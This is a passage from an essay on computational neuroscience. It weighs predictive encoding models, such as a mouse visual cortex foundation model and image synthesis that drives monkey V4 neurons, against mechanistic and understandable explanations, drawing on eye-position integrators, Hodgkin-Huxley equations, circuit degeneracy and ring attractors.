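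Measuring a model against the agreement between animals can change how good it looks. Suppose the model with a normalised correlation of 0.71 is predicting one monkey's neurons, and another monkey's neurons predict them with a score of 0.79. The model has reached 90% of the second monkey's score, so most of its apparent shortfall was ordinary variation between individuals. Feather and colleagues report that models already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on standard recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. They conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks more than it needs small improvements on the old ones. But in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models are still far below the agreement between animals.

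The test is weak when there are few animals, because small samples can easily show no significant difference. Many monkey experiments use two animals, which give one pair, or two if predicting A from B counts separately from predicting B from A. With so few distances, no rank-based test could find a difference at the usual 5% level however bad the model was, so the decision would rest on comparing the averages. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that sparse or noisy recordings can let too many models pass. They propose checking whether the agreement between animals is still rising as neurons, stimuli and repeats are added, and collecting more data if it is.

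Critics of benchmarks cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Feather and colleagues reply that scores on the usual measures have levelled off or fallen as artificial networks have grown, which would be odd if the scores were easy to inflate. That is some evidence against deliberate gaming, but a score that is hard to raise can still reward the wrong thing. Their proposal to use several measures helps more, provided the measures don't all miss the same thing.

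Feather and colleagues also argue from history that models should be judged by their predictions. Researchers have long built models of vision from features they could describe mathematically, such as small striped patches for V1, but these models predicted the activity of large populations of neurons less well than trained networks do. Feather and colleagues suspect that neural populations are too varied for anyone to design a good model by hand. They add that people disagree about what counts as interpretable, whereas anyone can check a prediction, and that a network that predicts well is easier to study than a brain.

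### A model of the mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues' neural foundation model shows how much prediction from recordings has improved. A recording session lasts about an hour, because the mouse loses attention and the equipment drifts, and this provides little data for training a large network. The researchers therefore pooled sessions to train the model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses from six visual areas to natural videos. The mice had their heads fixed in place but could walk on a treadmill, and a camera tracked their eyes.

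The model has four modules. The perspective module uses pupil position to compute which part of the screen falls on each part of the mouse's retina. The modulation module takes in running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert the animal is. Their outputs go to the core, the largest module, which extracts 512 features at each location and combines what is on the screen now with what came before. The readout then uses the formula given earlier to predict each neuron's activity from these features. Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the model's advantage to the amount of training data.

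The comparison with networks trained on one mouse alone covered four new mice, with between 4 and 76 minutes of training video each. The two kinds of model differed only in where their core came from, so any difference in accuracy must come from the core. Models with the shared core were more accurate on videos, still photographs and artificial patterns. They were also more accurate in a large anatomical project with only 33 to 53 minutes of training data per scan, where the median normalised correlation rose from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

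A good enough model can stand in for an animal in some experiments. Wang and colleagues showed moving patterns to three mice and to their models, then compared the preferred orientations of about 30,000 neurons. For the 11% of neurons most sharply tuned in the model, the typical difference was 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, it was 7 degrees. Researchers can also keep using the model after the mouse is dead, which matters in the anatomical project because mapping the connections destroys the tissue. But the model covers only parts of the visual system in mice that are passively watching a screen, and how it works inside and how that relates to the brain's mechanism are separate questions.

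Researchers have tried the same approach on people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from Meta trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people to predict responses to video, sound and language. The paper reports that the model works for new stimuli, tasks and people, with several times the accuracy of traditional linear encoding models. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds, and speech*, its predictions often matched the typical response better than any single person's scan did. This can happen because a single scan contains a lot of noise and one person's peculiarities, both of which shrink in an average over many people. A model that beats individual scans on this measure is a good model of the average brain,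 but it may still predict a particular patient's responses poorly.

### Designing images to control neurons

A model that accurately predicts neural activity can also be used to control it. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a model to create pictures designed to put neurons in a monkey's V4 into a state they chose. V4 lies between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, and many of its neurons respond to curves and textures.

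Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* explains that DiCarlo's group trains neural networks on more than a million images, each labelled with its most prominent object. Bashivan and colleagues started from such a task-trained network. They recorded from sites in V4 while monkeys looked at pictures, then fitted a readout from the network's units to each site. A site is a point on an electrode that picks up one neuron or a few neighbours.

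With the model fixed, they searched for new pictures. The search begins with an arbitrary image and calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the predicted response. It then moves every pixel slightly in the useful direction and repeats the calculation many times:

new image = old image + step size × (rate at which the predicted response changes with each pixel)

The researchers designed one set of pictures to make a single site as active as possible, and another to make one site very active while keeping the rest of the recorded population quiet. The second goal is much harder, because neighbouring sites often respond to the same part of the picture and have similar preferences. The researchers then showed both sets to the monkeys.

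The pictures made the targeted sites more active than natural images did. Control of whole populations was imperfect, but it worked even for sites with overlapping receptive fields, and Bashivan and colleagues describe it as unprecedented. One of the researchers told Neuroscience News that the model was "already useful" whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

Control is a harder test than fit for two reasons. First, the held-out pictures in an ordinary test resemble the training pictures, so a model can score well by relying on coincidences that hold in both. Grass is usually green and finely textured, so a model that wrongly links a neuron's response to green instead of texture would still do well on photographs. A synthesised picture can be green without being textured, which would expose the mistake. Second, the search for a picture to synthesise favours the model's most extreme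 predictions, which are often wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that some odd pattern will excite a neuron, the search is likely to find that pattern, and the monkey's response will show the error.

When a picture designed with a model raises a neuron's activity, the model is right about that picture but may be wrong about many others. Nobody knows the neuron's true maximum, so another picture might drive it higher. And because a picture acts through the monkey's eyes, it also affects other neurons, so this kind of control cannot show what a single neuron contributes to behaviour.

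Other studies have extended the method to new species and stimuli. Also in 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues designed images for individual neurons in mouse V1 and found that the most effective ones often contained more complicated shapes than the striped patches of the standard account. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in the human language areas, and confirmed the effect with fMRI in people whose data they had not used to build the model. Mehrer and colleagues went further by changing neurons' activity directly with electrical currents and measuring behaviour, using a model to predict how the currents would shift monkeys' choices.

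### Where prediction is enough in medicine

Bashivan hopes such methods will eventually help treat mood disorders. He told Medical Xpress, in *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* (2019), that a good model of the neurons involved in a disorder could help researchers drive those neurons in a way that relieved it. An encoding model could predict which picture produces which activity, but researchers would still have to establish that changing the activity improves the patient's mood, since the unusual activity might be a result of the disorder and not a cause.

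A forecast is enough when a doctor only has to decide who is at risk. Yarkoni and Westfall discuss a study of 692 adolescents that used brain scans, genes and behaviour at 14 to predict binge drinking at 16. The predictions were correct up to 70% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Smoking at 14 correlated with later binge drinking at 0.75, so a doctor could have done almost as well by asking whether the teenager smoked. Either forecast could help to decide who should get extra support, but not what the support should be, because getting a teenager to stop smoking might have no effect on their drinking.

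Brain-computer interfaces are the most favourable case for prediction. They turn a paralysed person's brain activity into commands for a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. The person attempts a series of movements while electrodes record from the motor cortex, and a program called a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which movements. A decoder is the reverse of an encoding model because it takes brain activity as its input. Engineers don't need to know how the motor cortex produces movement, because the device only has to predict what the user intends, and the user can see and correct its errors. However, earlier stimulation experiments and the effects of injuries did help surgeons decide where to put the electrodes.

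Feather and colleagues say that an accurate model could also let engineers test interventions in simulation first. They note that for a brain-computer interface, matching the individual may be more important than matching the population. If the device stimulates the brain, the model must also predict the effects of the current.

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant an electrode and pass rapid pulses through it, helps patients even though researchers still argue about why it works. In the 1980s surgeons treated severe tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They first passed a current through the electrode to check that it was in the right place, and Alim Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble noticed that fast pulses alone stopped the tremor. The treatment supports the claim that something can be useful before anyone understands it, but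 this knowledge came from an intervention, because surgeons learned that the current stopped the tremor by switching it on and off. Much of the case for a later target for Parkinson's disease, the subthalamic nucleus, also came from interventions, including a 1990 finding that destroying it relieved symptoms in monkeys with a drug-induced form of the disease.

L-DOPA, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, depended even more on causal knowledge. In the late 1950s Arvid Carlsson and colleagues gave animals a drug that depletes dopamine and other chemical messengers, and the animals stopped moving. L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, got them moving again. Researchers in Vienna then found very little dopamine in the brains of people who had died with Parkinson's disease. That finding alone would have let doctors predict the disease from a chemical measurement, but the shortage might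 still have been a harmless side effect of dying cells. Carlsson's experiments gave doctors a reason to think that replacing the dopamine would help. They also needed to know that L-DOPA, unlike dopamine, can pass from the blood into the brain.

Doctors could treat Parkinson's disease with levodopa without knowing why a lack of dopamine makes people slow, a question Krakauer and colleagues were still asking in 2017. But many patients develop involuntary movements after some years on the drug, and the simple idea of replacing a missing chemical gave little reason to expect this.

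## The case for mechanism

A forecast based on how a brain normally behaves may fail once an injury, a drug or an electrode changes it. Philosophers known as mechanists argue that neuroscientists therefore need to know which parts produce a phenomenon and how they affect one another. On this view, a model can forecast neural activity very accurately without explaining it.

### Parts, activities and what-if questions

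In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. The organisation matters as much as the parts, since the molecules would not arrive if the cells were too far apart. Machamer and colleagues picture a mechanism as a chain, A→B→C, in which each arrow stands for an activity, and an explanation has a gap wherever researchers can't say what that activity is.

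Many later philosophers dropped the word "regular" from the definition because some mechanisms work only once or unreliably, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). The entry also says that correlations and mere spatial arrangements, such as a jigsaw puzzle, are not mechanisms. A connectome is therefore not a mechanism without an account of what the neurons do.

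Mechanists care about parts largely because of an idea from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he proposed that an explanation lets people answer questions about what would happen if things were different. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) illustrates this with a car's speedometer. The pointer predicts the car's speed very well, but it isn't one of the parts that make the car move. Someone who relies only on the pointer can predict the speed until the pointer sticks, but won't know how a blocked fuel line would affect the car.

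Van Bree thinks much of cognitive neuroscience has not yet found mechanisms. Researchers might find four regions active during language processing, stimulate them to show that each matters, and work out the order in which they act. They would then know where and when to look for the mechanism, but not how the neurons in any of the regions turn sounds into words.

### Which parts belong to a mechanism

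Most of what is inside an animal has nothing to do with any given behaviour, so mechanists need a test for which parts to include. Carl Craver proposed one, called mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, apply it to a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism if

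1. it is part of the worm,
2. changing its activity changes the worm's reversal, and
3. making the worm reverse changes its activity.

To check the second condition, researchers can silence the neuron and see whether a tap on the head still produces the response, or stimulate the neuron without a tap. To check the third, they tap the head and record from the neuron.

A component must pass the test in both directions. Stopping a monkey's heart would end all its eye movements, but moving the eyes hardly changes the heartbeat, so the heart does not count as part of the eye-movement system. A neuron might fire whenever the eyes move only because it receives a copy of the command, in which case silencing it would not affect the movement.

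Critics, notably Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, objected that the third condition is incoherent. In Woodward's theory, testing whether X causes Y means changing X without changing Y by some other route. But ALML's firing is part of the reversal, and nobody can change the reversal as a whole without changing at least one of its parts. Craver and colleagues accept the point and redescribe the experiments. The researcher intervenes on the tap that starts the process and records both the neuron and the backward movement that ends it. Together the experiments show that the neuron's activity lies on a causal path from the tap to the movement.

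They also added a requirement that the activity match across experiments. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and a researcher makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. Both experiments activate the neuron, but the activity differs, so the second is poor evidence about what happens after a tap. Optogenetics has the same problem whenever light makes cells fire in a way they never do naturally. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call the criticism of the original test "decisive", though they acknowledge that the revised version is gaining ground in several fields.

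Passing the test is enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but a part that fails may still belong. Craver counts a part as irrelevant only if changing the part doesn't change the mechanism's behavior and changing the behavior doesn't change the part. If only one of these changes has an effect, the test doesn't settle whether the part belongs.

### The mapping requirement

Many models in neuroscience are equations rather than lists of parts. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to real parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables to causal relations between the parts. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, uses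 the same idea to separate models that explain from those that only describe or predict accurately.

One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. If people wag their two index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror symmetry. The model describes how the phase difference between the fingers, φ, changes:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

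Alternation, in which φ is 180 degrees, is stable only while b/a is greater than ¼, so the switch occurs if b/a falls to ¼ as the fingers speed up. The equation predicts the switch well, but a and b do not stand for any muscle, neuron or connection, so it does not show what damage to a particular nerve would do. Kaplan and Craver therefore regard a model of this kind as a description of the phenomenon.

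### How the brain holds the eyes still

The network that holds eye position is an example of what a model can gain from the mapping. People and many animals move their eyes in quick jumps called saccades, about twice a second. Each saccade begins with a burst of spikes in the brainstem whose rate follows the eye's velocity. The burst soon ends, but the eye muscles need a steady signal to keep the eye in its new position. The network produces this signal by integrating velocity, or adding it up over time, to get position, so researchers call it the oculomotor integrator. It works even in the dark, where the animal cannot use vision to correct drift. According to *The performance of mind*, theorists proposed that such a network must exist about two decades before researchers located it in the prepositus nuclei of the brainstem.

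A single neuron cannot easily do the job. *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations* puts the time over which one neuron's response to a brief input decays at about 5 milliseconds. A possible solution is for neurons to excite one another, so that the population keeps replacing the activity it loses. The simplest model of this treats the whole population as one unit:

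τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I

Here r is the population's firing rate above its resting level, I is the input from the burst neurons, and τ is the time over which activity would fade without feedback. The term −r represents the fading, and wr is the activity that the population feeds back to itself.

During a saccade, the input pushes the firing rate up. If w is close to 1, the first two terms nearly cancel and r rises by about I/τ every second, so the population adds up its input. After the saccade, I is zero and the equation becomes

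dr/dt = −[(1 − w)/τ] r

Its solution is r(t) = r(0)e^(−t/T), where T = τ/(1 − w). T is the holding time, after which the firing rate has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. If τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.995, T is 0.1/0.005, or 20 seconds. If eye position is proportional to r, an eye turned 20 degrees to the side would then drift back by about 1 degree in the first second.

If an injury removes 10% of the recurrent input, w falls to 0.8955 and T falls to 0.1/0.1045, or about 0.96 seconds. The eye then drifts about 13 degrees in the first second. This small loss has a large effect because holding the eye in place depends on the difference between w and 1, which has grown about twentyfold.

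A regression fitted only to intact animals would not predict the effect of this injury. It might correctly give an eye's position as 0.95 times its position a second earlier, and that rule would work on any number of new intact animals. After the injury the correct multiplier is 0.35, but the regression would still give 0.95 because it has no term for feedback.

The equation for r does not guarantee the right answer either. A population with a τ of 0.2 seconds and a w of 0.99 also has a holding time of 20 seconds, but losing 10% of its feedback would cut that to 1.8 seconds. If each neuron could sustain its own activity for 20 seconds without feedback, the loss would have no effect. Before the injury, the eyes would move identically in all these cases. To predict the injury's effect, researchers have to determine τ and w in real cells and connections, which is a practical reason to accept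 the mapping requirement.

### Comparing the model with the real circuit

The one-unit model leaves out noise, differences between neurons, and the mechanics of the eye. The real integrator also has a population of neurons on each side of the brain. In *Different roles for ipsilateral positive feedback and commissural inhibitory networks*, Inagaki and Hirata (2015) described two proposed sources of persistent activity, excitation within each side and inhibition between the sides, and wrote that nobody yet knew how each contributed.

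Inhibition between the sides can also act as positive feedback. When the left side becomes more active, it suppresses the right, which then suppresses the left less. If s is the strength of excitation within a side and c the strength of inhibition across, the left and right firing rates L and R change after a saccade according to

τ dL/dt = −L + sL − cR

τ dR/dt = −R + sR − cL

Eye position depends on the difference between the two sides, D = L − R. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

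τ dD/dt = −D + (s + c)D

This is the one-unit model again, with w equal to s + c. Researchers can therefore learn at most the sum of s and c by measuring eye position in intact animals, and they have to damage or silence part of the circuit to separate the two.

The results of doing so conflict. *Different Activation Mechanisms of Excitatory Networks in the Rat Oculomotor Integrators* cites a study in which lesions of the inhibitory connections between the two sides sharply reduced monkeys' holding time. The paper's own measurements in rats showed that excitation within one side was too brief to account for gaze holding on its own. Both findings suggest that c matters. But *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* describes an experiment in which a drug silenced the integrator on one side. The animals could still hold their eyes steady in the half of the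 range opposite the silenced side, and the remaining neurons kept firing stably there. If holding always depended on exchange between the sides, the eyes should have drifted everywhere. The species may differ, or the monkey lesions may have damaged more than the crossing connections.

Other results fit the idea of adjustable feedback but not a single w. *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* (Okamura, Baker and Hirata, 2011) reports that experimenters can use visual feedback to make the integrator leaky, as if w had fallen further below 1, or unstable, as if it had risen above 1. But Inagaki and Hirata cite experiments that changed gaze holding separately for the nasal and temporal halves of the eye's range, which a single w for the whole network cannot explain.

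Another difficulty is how precise w must be. If τ were 5 milliseconds, w would have to be 0.99975 for a holding time of 20 seconds, and it is hard to see how a growing, changing brain could keep w so close to 1. *The performance of mind* suggests NMDA synapses as a partial answer, because they make synaptic currents last about 100 times longer. Slower currents raise τ, so w can be less precise.

Philosophers of mechanism would call the one-unit model a how-possibly model because it describes how a mechanism might produce the phenomenon. The evidence for recurrent networks supports the model's main idea, but researchers would need to know what excitation and inhibition each contribute to have a how-actually model of a particular animal.

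### Did Hodgkin and Huxley explain the spike?

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a set of equations for the spike, also called the action potential, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at chosen values and measured the currents that flowed. Their main equation says that the membrane's voltage V changes as charge builds up on it:

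C dV/dt = injected current − sodium current − potassium current − leak

Hodgkin and Huxley described the potassium current as Gn⁴(V − E), where G is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing, and n is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with voltage. The sodium current has a similar form, with m³h in place of n⁴, where m and h are also numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage. From measurements at fixed voltages, they calculated that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres a second. The measured speed was 21.2 metres a second.

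At the time, nobody had identified ion channels, the proteins that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power of n in their equations because it fitted the data. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the added complexity. They also warned that the equations' success did not show that they were more than an empirical description of the permeability changes, and that quite different equations might have done as well.

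Craver agrees with that warning. He considers the model a mechanism sketch, a description with gaps for parts that researchers have yet to find, because it doesn't explain how the membrane changes its permeability. Marcel Weber replied in *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008) that although some of the equations were fitted to data, they are still explanatory because they contain relations that hold when experimenters intervene. Arnon Levy argued in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014) that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left out molecular detail to explain how many small events together produce the behaviour of the whole cell.

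Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. The equations explain well why the voltage rises and then falls, even by Kaplan and Craver's standard, because the terms for stored charge and for the sodium and potassium currents correspond to real features of the membrane that experimenters can change separately. Halving the sodium outside the cell, for instance, takes about 17 millivolts off the voltage at which sodium stops flowing, which lowers the peak of the spike. But the equations don't explain why the membrane lets in more sodium when the voltage rises, since m, h and n only describe what happens. Biologists later discovered that the potassium channel has four subunits, matching the exponent in n⁴, but Hodgkin and Huxley picked that exponent partly for convenience, so the match is weak evidence that they had already found the mechanism.

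### Explanations without a list of parts

Some critics think that neuroscientists often explain things without describing a mechanism at all. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues against the mapping requirement using calculations that appear in many neural circuits. In one of them, divisive normalisation, a neuron's response depends on its own input x and on the inputs to its neighbours:

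response = x² / (σ² + sum of x² over the neighbours)

where σ is a constant. Normalisation has the effect, for example, of keeping a V1 cell's orientation preference the same when the contrast of the picture changes. Different circuits seem to perform it with different biological parts. One explanation for why it is so common is efficient coding, the idea that neurons use their limited range of firing rates to carry as much information as possible. Neighbouring neurons respond to overlapping features of a scene, and dividing by their combined activity removes some of the repetition. This explanation does not depend on which cells or synapses do the dividing.

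Mechanists can reply that efficient coding may explain why brains normalise but not how. Someone who knew only why could not predict the effect of a drug that blocks inhibition in V1. Mechanists who reply this way defend the need for mechanisms, but they concede that some good explanations are of another kind. Machamer and colleagues allowed for this in 2000, when they said they were not claiming that all explanations describe mechanisms. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, reads Kaplan and Craver as making the stronger claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, and the example of normalisation counts against that claim.

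Network neuroscientists represent brain regions as points and the relations between them as links, and often explain a result by the pattern of links. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (Bassett and Bertolero, 2019) discusses connector hubs, regions whose links spread across many different groups of regions. People with stronger hubs tend to have more clearly separated groups and to do better on cognitive tests, while damage to hubs reduces the separation and causes a wide range of impairments.

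Bassett and Bertolero regard such accounts as potentially mechanistic because they think the parts of a mechanism can be any size, from molecules to whole brain regions. This is a good answer where the links are nerve fibres that carry signals. In many of these networks, though, a link only means that activity in two regions is correlated, as it might be if both received input from a third. The pattern of links would not meet the mapping requirement until experiments showed which links are causal.

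Another common objection is that mechanists value detail for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mapping requirement calls for some detail about the mechanism, not as much as possible. The entry's writers include prominent mechanists, and at least some of the writers share part of this worry. They think the wish to use the latest tools often drives scientists to collect microscopic data that has little relevance to the system they are studying.

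The eye-position example supports them. The one-unit model explains why a small loss of feedback has such a large effect, and a list of every ion channel in every neuron would make the reason harder to see. But the model can't explain why the two halves of the eye's range adapt separately, so answering that question requires more detail.

### Backups and misleading ablations

Krakauer and colleagues warned that showing a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour does not explain how the animal produces it. Bassett and Bertolero add that a necessary part may do something different from what the experimenter supposes. If a dirt bike's chain breaks, the rear wheel stops, but the chain only passes on force that the engine generates. Similarly, a brain region might be necessary for a calculation because it supplies the input to the region that performs the calculation.

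Backup neurons cause the opposite error. If either of two neurons can trigger a movement, silencing one has no effect because the other takes over, so a researcher who silences them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In Shiu and colleagues' fly simulation, most of the neurons that could trigger feeding were not individually necessary for the normal response.

Mutual manipulability handles this case better than a simple test of necessity does. Each of the two neurons fires when the movement occurs and can trigger it when stimulated, so failing a silencing test doesn't rule either one out. Researchers can also silence neurons in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A group of 20 neurons contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

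Some philosophers define components in a way that allows for backup mechanisms. On one account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a component is an indispensable part of a mechanism that is sufficient to produce the phenomenon. The component need not be sufficient by itself, and it still counts as a component even if other mechanisms could have produced the same result.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

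Circuits can also produce the same behaviour with different settings of the same parts, which biologists call degeneracy. The best-known example comes from the nerve cells that control the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three types of these cells fire repeatedly in a fixed order, producing the pyloric rhythm.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the membrane conductances of each cell and the strength of each synapse. They compared each version's activity with the rhythms of real animals, using features such as the period and the timing of each cell's bursts. Many versions matched, and some with almost indistinguishable rhythms had very different cells and synapses. The researchers suggested that healthy animals might therefore differ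 considerably in the properties that control the rhythm.

The search was a simulation, so it shows what circuits of this type can do, not how much real animals vary. It also tested the circuits under only one set of conditions. But there is some evidence of degeneracy in other systems. The study of rat integrators mentioned above found that the horizontal gaze network relies on one type of glutamate receptor and the vertical gaze network on another, though both hold the eyes still. Couch (2023), in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*, makes the more general point that neurons could produce the same kind of signal with different numbers of channels in different places.

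Degeneracy makes it unclear what "the" mechanism of the pyloric rhythm is. Each animal could have its own mechanism, defined by its conductances and synaptic strengths. This is the most accurate answer, but it doesn't explain why the animals behave alike. The mechanism could also be what the working circuits share, such as three types of cell that inhibit one another in a particular pattern. This description covers many animals, but most of the 20 million simulated circuits had the same pattern and failed to produce a normal rhythm. A fuller answer would also include how the conductances and synaptic strengths have to be related, for example that a stronger synapse in one place must go with a weaker current in another.

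Averaging over animals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rhythm is normal only if the product of two conductances is 4. One healthy animal has values of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Each conductance averages 2.5, and the product of the averages is 6.25, so a model built from them would not produce a normal rhythm.

Ross argues that neuroscientists sometimes explain why physically different neurons behave alike by using mathematics to show that most of their differences don't matter, and that the mechanist account cannot accommodate such explanations. Mechanists could answer that knowing which details are irrelevant is knowledge about the mechanism. Whether the minimal models used in these explanations satisfy the mapping requirement is still disputed.

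For a doctor, though, the differences between individuals can matter a great deal. In the two-sided model of the eye-position network, one patient might have an s of 0.9 and a c of 0.095, and another an s of 0.99 and a c of 0.005. Both would have a w of 0.995 and hold their gaze for 20 seconds. A drug that blocked the inhibition between the two sides would reduce the first patient's holding time to 1 second and the second patient's to 10.

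## The case for explanations people can understand

The model is small enough to work through on paper, so a doctor can tell how the two patients with different values of s and c would respond to the drug. Many scientists want models that people can reason with like this. They argue that people still choose experiments, notice strange results and apply old ideas to new problems, and that people can do little of this with a model they don't understand.

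### Three meanings of understanding

People use "understanding" to mean at least three things. One is the feeling of insight when something suddenly seems clear. Another is the ability to answer what-if questions, such as what would happen to a spike if there were less sodium outside the cell. A third is having a short, true description of something, such as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations.

A person can know a theory, predict what a system will do, or feel that they understand it, without doing the other two. A student can memorise the equations for the action potential and have no idea how less sodium would change it. An experienced nurse can often predict how a patient will react to a drug without having a theory of why. And people can feel that they understand something when their theory of it is false.

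### Theories that scientists can use

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science left understanding to psychologists. Carl Hempel argued that an explanation is a logical argument from laws to the fact that needs explaining, and that its validity doesn't depend on who reads it. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, reply that understanding involves a person as well as a theory and a phenomenon, so it depends on what that person can do. It still isn't a matter of opinion, because examiners test understanding all the time, as the philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out in 1962.

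In *From Explanation to Understanding*, de Regt (2019) defines a theory's intelligibility as the value scientists attribute to the qualities that make it easier to use. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself.

Theories have to be usable because models don't follow from them automatically. Nineteenth-century physicists explained why squeezing a gas raises its pressure by treating the gas as tiny particles that obey Newton's laws. But Newton's laws alone don't determine which features of real molecules a physicist can safely ignore. Deciding that takes judgement, and de Regt thinks scientists can only exercise it with a theory they know how to use.

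By de Regt's test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. With the particle theory, for example, anyone can see that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the particles move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises. De Regt therefore requires scientists to be able to answer what-if questions. He gives the feeling of insight no role in judging theories, and he doesn't require the theory to be true.

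Gao and Ganguli propose almost the same benchmark for neuroscience. They take it from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For instance, physicists can say a good deal about how water will flow without solving the full equations of fluid motion every time.

Gao and Ganguli want a hierarchy of simple models of the brain at different levels of detail, each of which predicts the important features of behaviour at its own level. By comparing the levels, researchers would learn which biological details matter for a behaviour and which they can leave out. This goal requires both the ability to answer what-if questions and a short description that is accurate enough to predict behaviour. Gao and Ganguli argued from the example of artificial networks that complete data would not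 supply either. In 2015 researchers had complete data on these networks, including their whole training history, but still could not explain in any meaningful way how they worked.

Gao and Ganguli think researchers learn even more when they study all the models that fit the data. In one of their examples, biologists worked out how many networks could produce the yeast cell's cycle of growth and division. The number was extremely large, but only 3% of the networks were more robust than the one yeast has. This suggests that evolution favoured robustness, which nobody could have learned from a single model of yeast, however accurate.

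### Ideas that move between fields

In an April 2026 essay for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that a compressed theory produces the feeling of understanding because it is short enough for people to run in their heads. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but gives people no model to reason from.

Zador values compression mainly because it lets people carry an idea from one field to another. Hubel and Wiesel's work on V1 led to the idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors. Neuroscientists applied this idea to other senses, and it inspired the convolutional networks used in computer vision. Psychologists developed drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. Neuroscientists later used these models to explain why some neurons in the monkey's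 parietal cortex fire faster and faster before a choice.

This argument depends on descriptions being both short and true, since an idea that only happened to fit V1 would have been of little use to engineers. Zador adds that Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets barely better than Ptolemy's, but the same law also applied to falling apples and the tides. He also cites an experiment in which a neural network accurately predicted simulated orbits without learning the law of gravity.

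Large predictive models can also apply what they have learned to new cases. Wang and colleagues' network generalized from one set of mice to another and from natural videos to artificial patterns, although nobody had stated what it had learned. But it was still a model of mouse vision. To apply the idea of layered detectors to photographs on a computer, someone had to be able to state the idea.

### How a ring of neurons could track direction

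One of Zador's examples of a compressed theory is the ring attractor, which theorists proposed decades ago to explain how animals keep track of the direction they are facing. Mammals have head-direction neurons, each of which fires most when the head points in a particular direction. These neurons keep firing in the dark and change their activity as the animal turns, so their activity can't depend only on what the animal sees.

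In the theory, the neurons behave as if they sat on a circle in order of their preferred directions. Each one excites its neighbours and inhibits the neurons on the far side. A group of neighbours can keep itself active in this way while silencing the rest, which produces a single bump of activity. The bump's position represents the animal's heading, and signals about turning speed push it round the circle. A simple version is

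τ dr(θ)/dt = −r(θ) + [I + average over θ′ of w(θ − θ′) r(θ′)]₊

w(θ − θ′) = 4 cos(θ − θ′) − 1

Here r(θ) is the firing rate of the neuron that prefers heading θ, τ is the fading time, as in the eye-position model, and I is a constant drive to every neuron. The weight w is the effect that the neuron preferring θ′ has on the neuron preferring θ. It is excitatory if the two headings are close and inhibitory if they are far apart. Negative values inside [ ]₊ count as zero.

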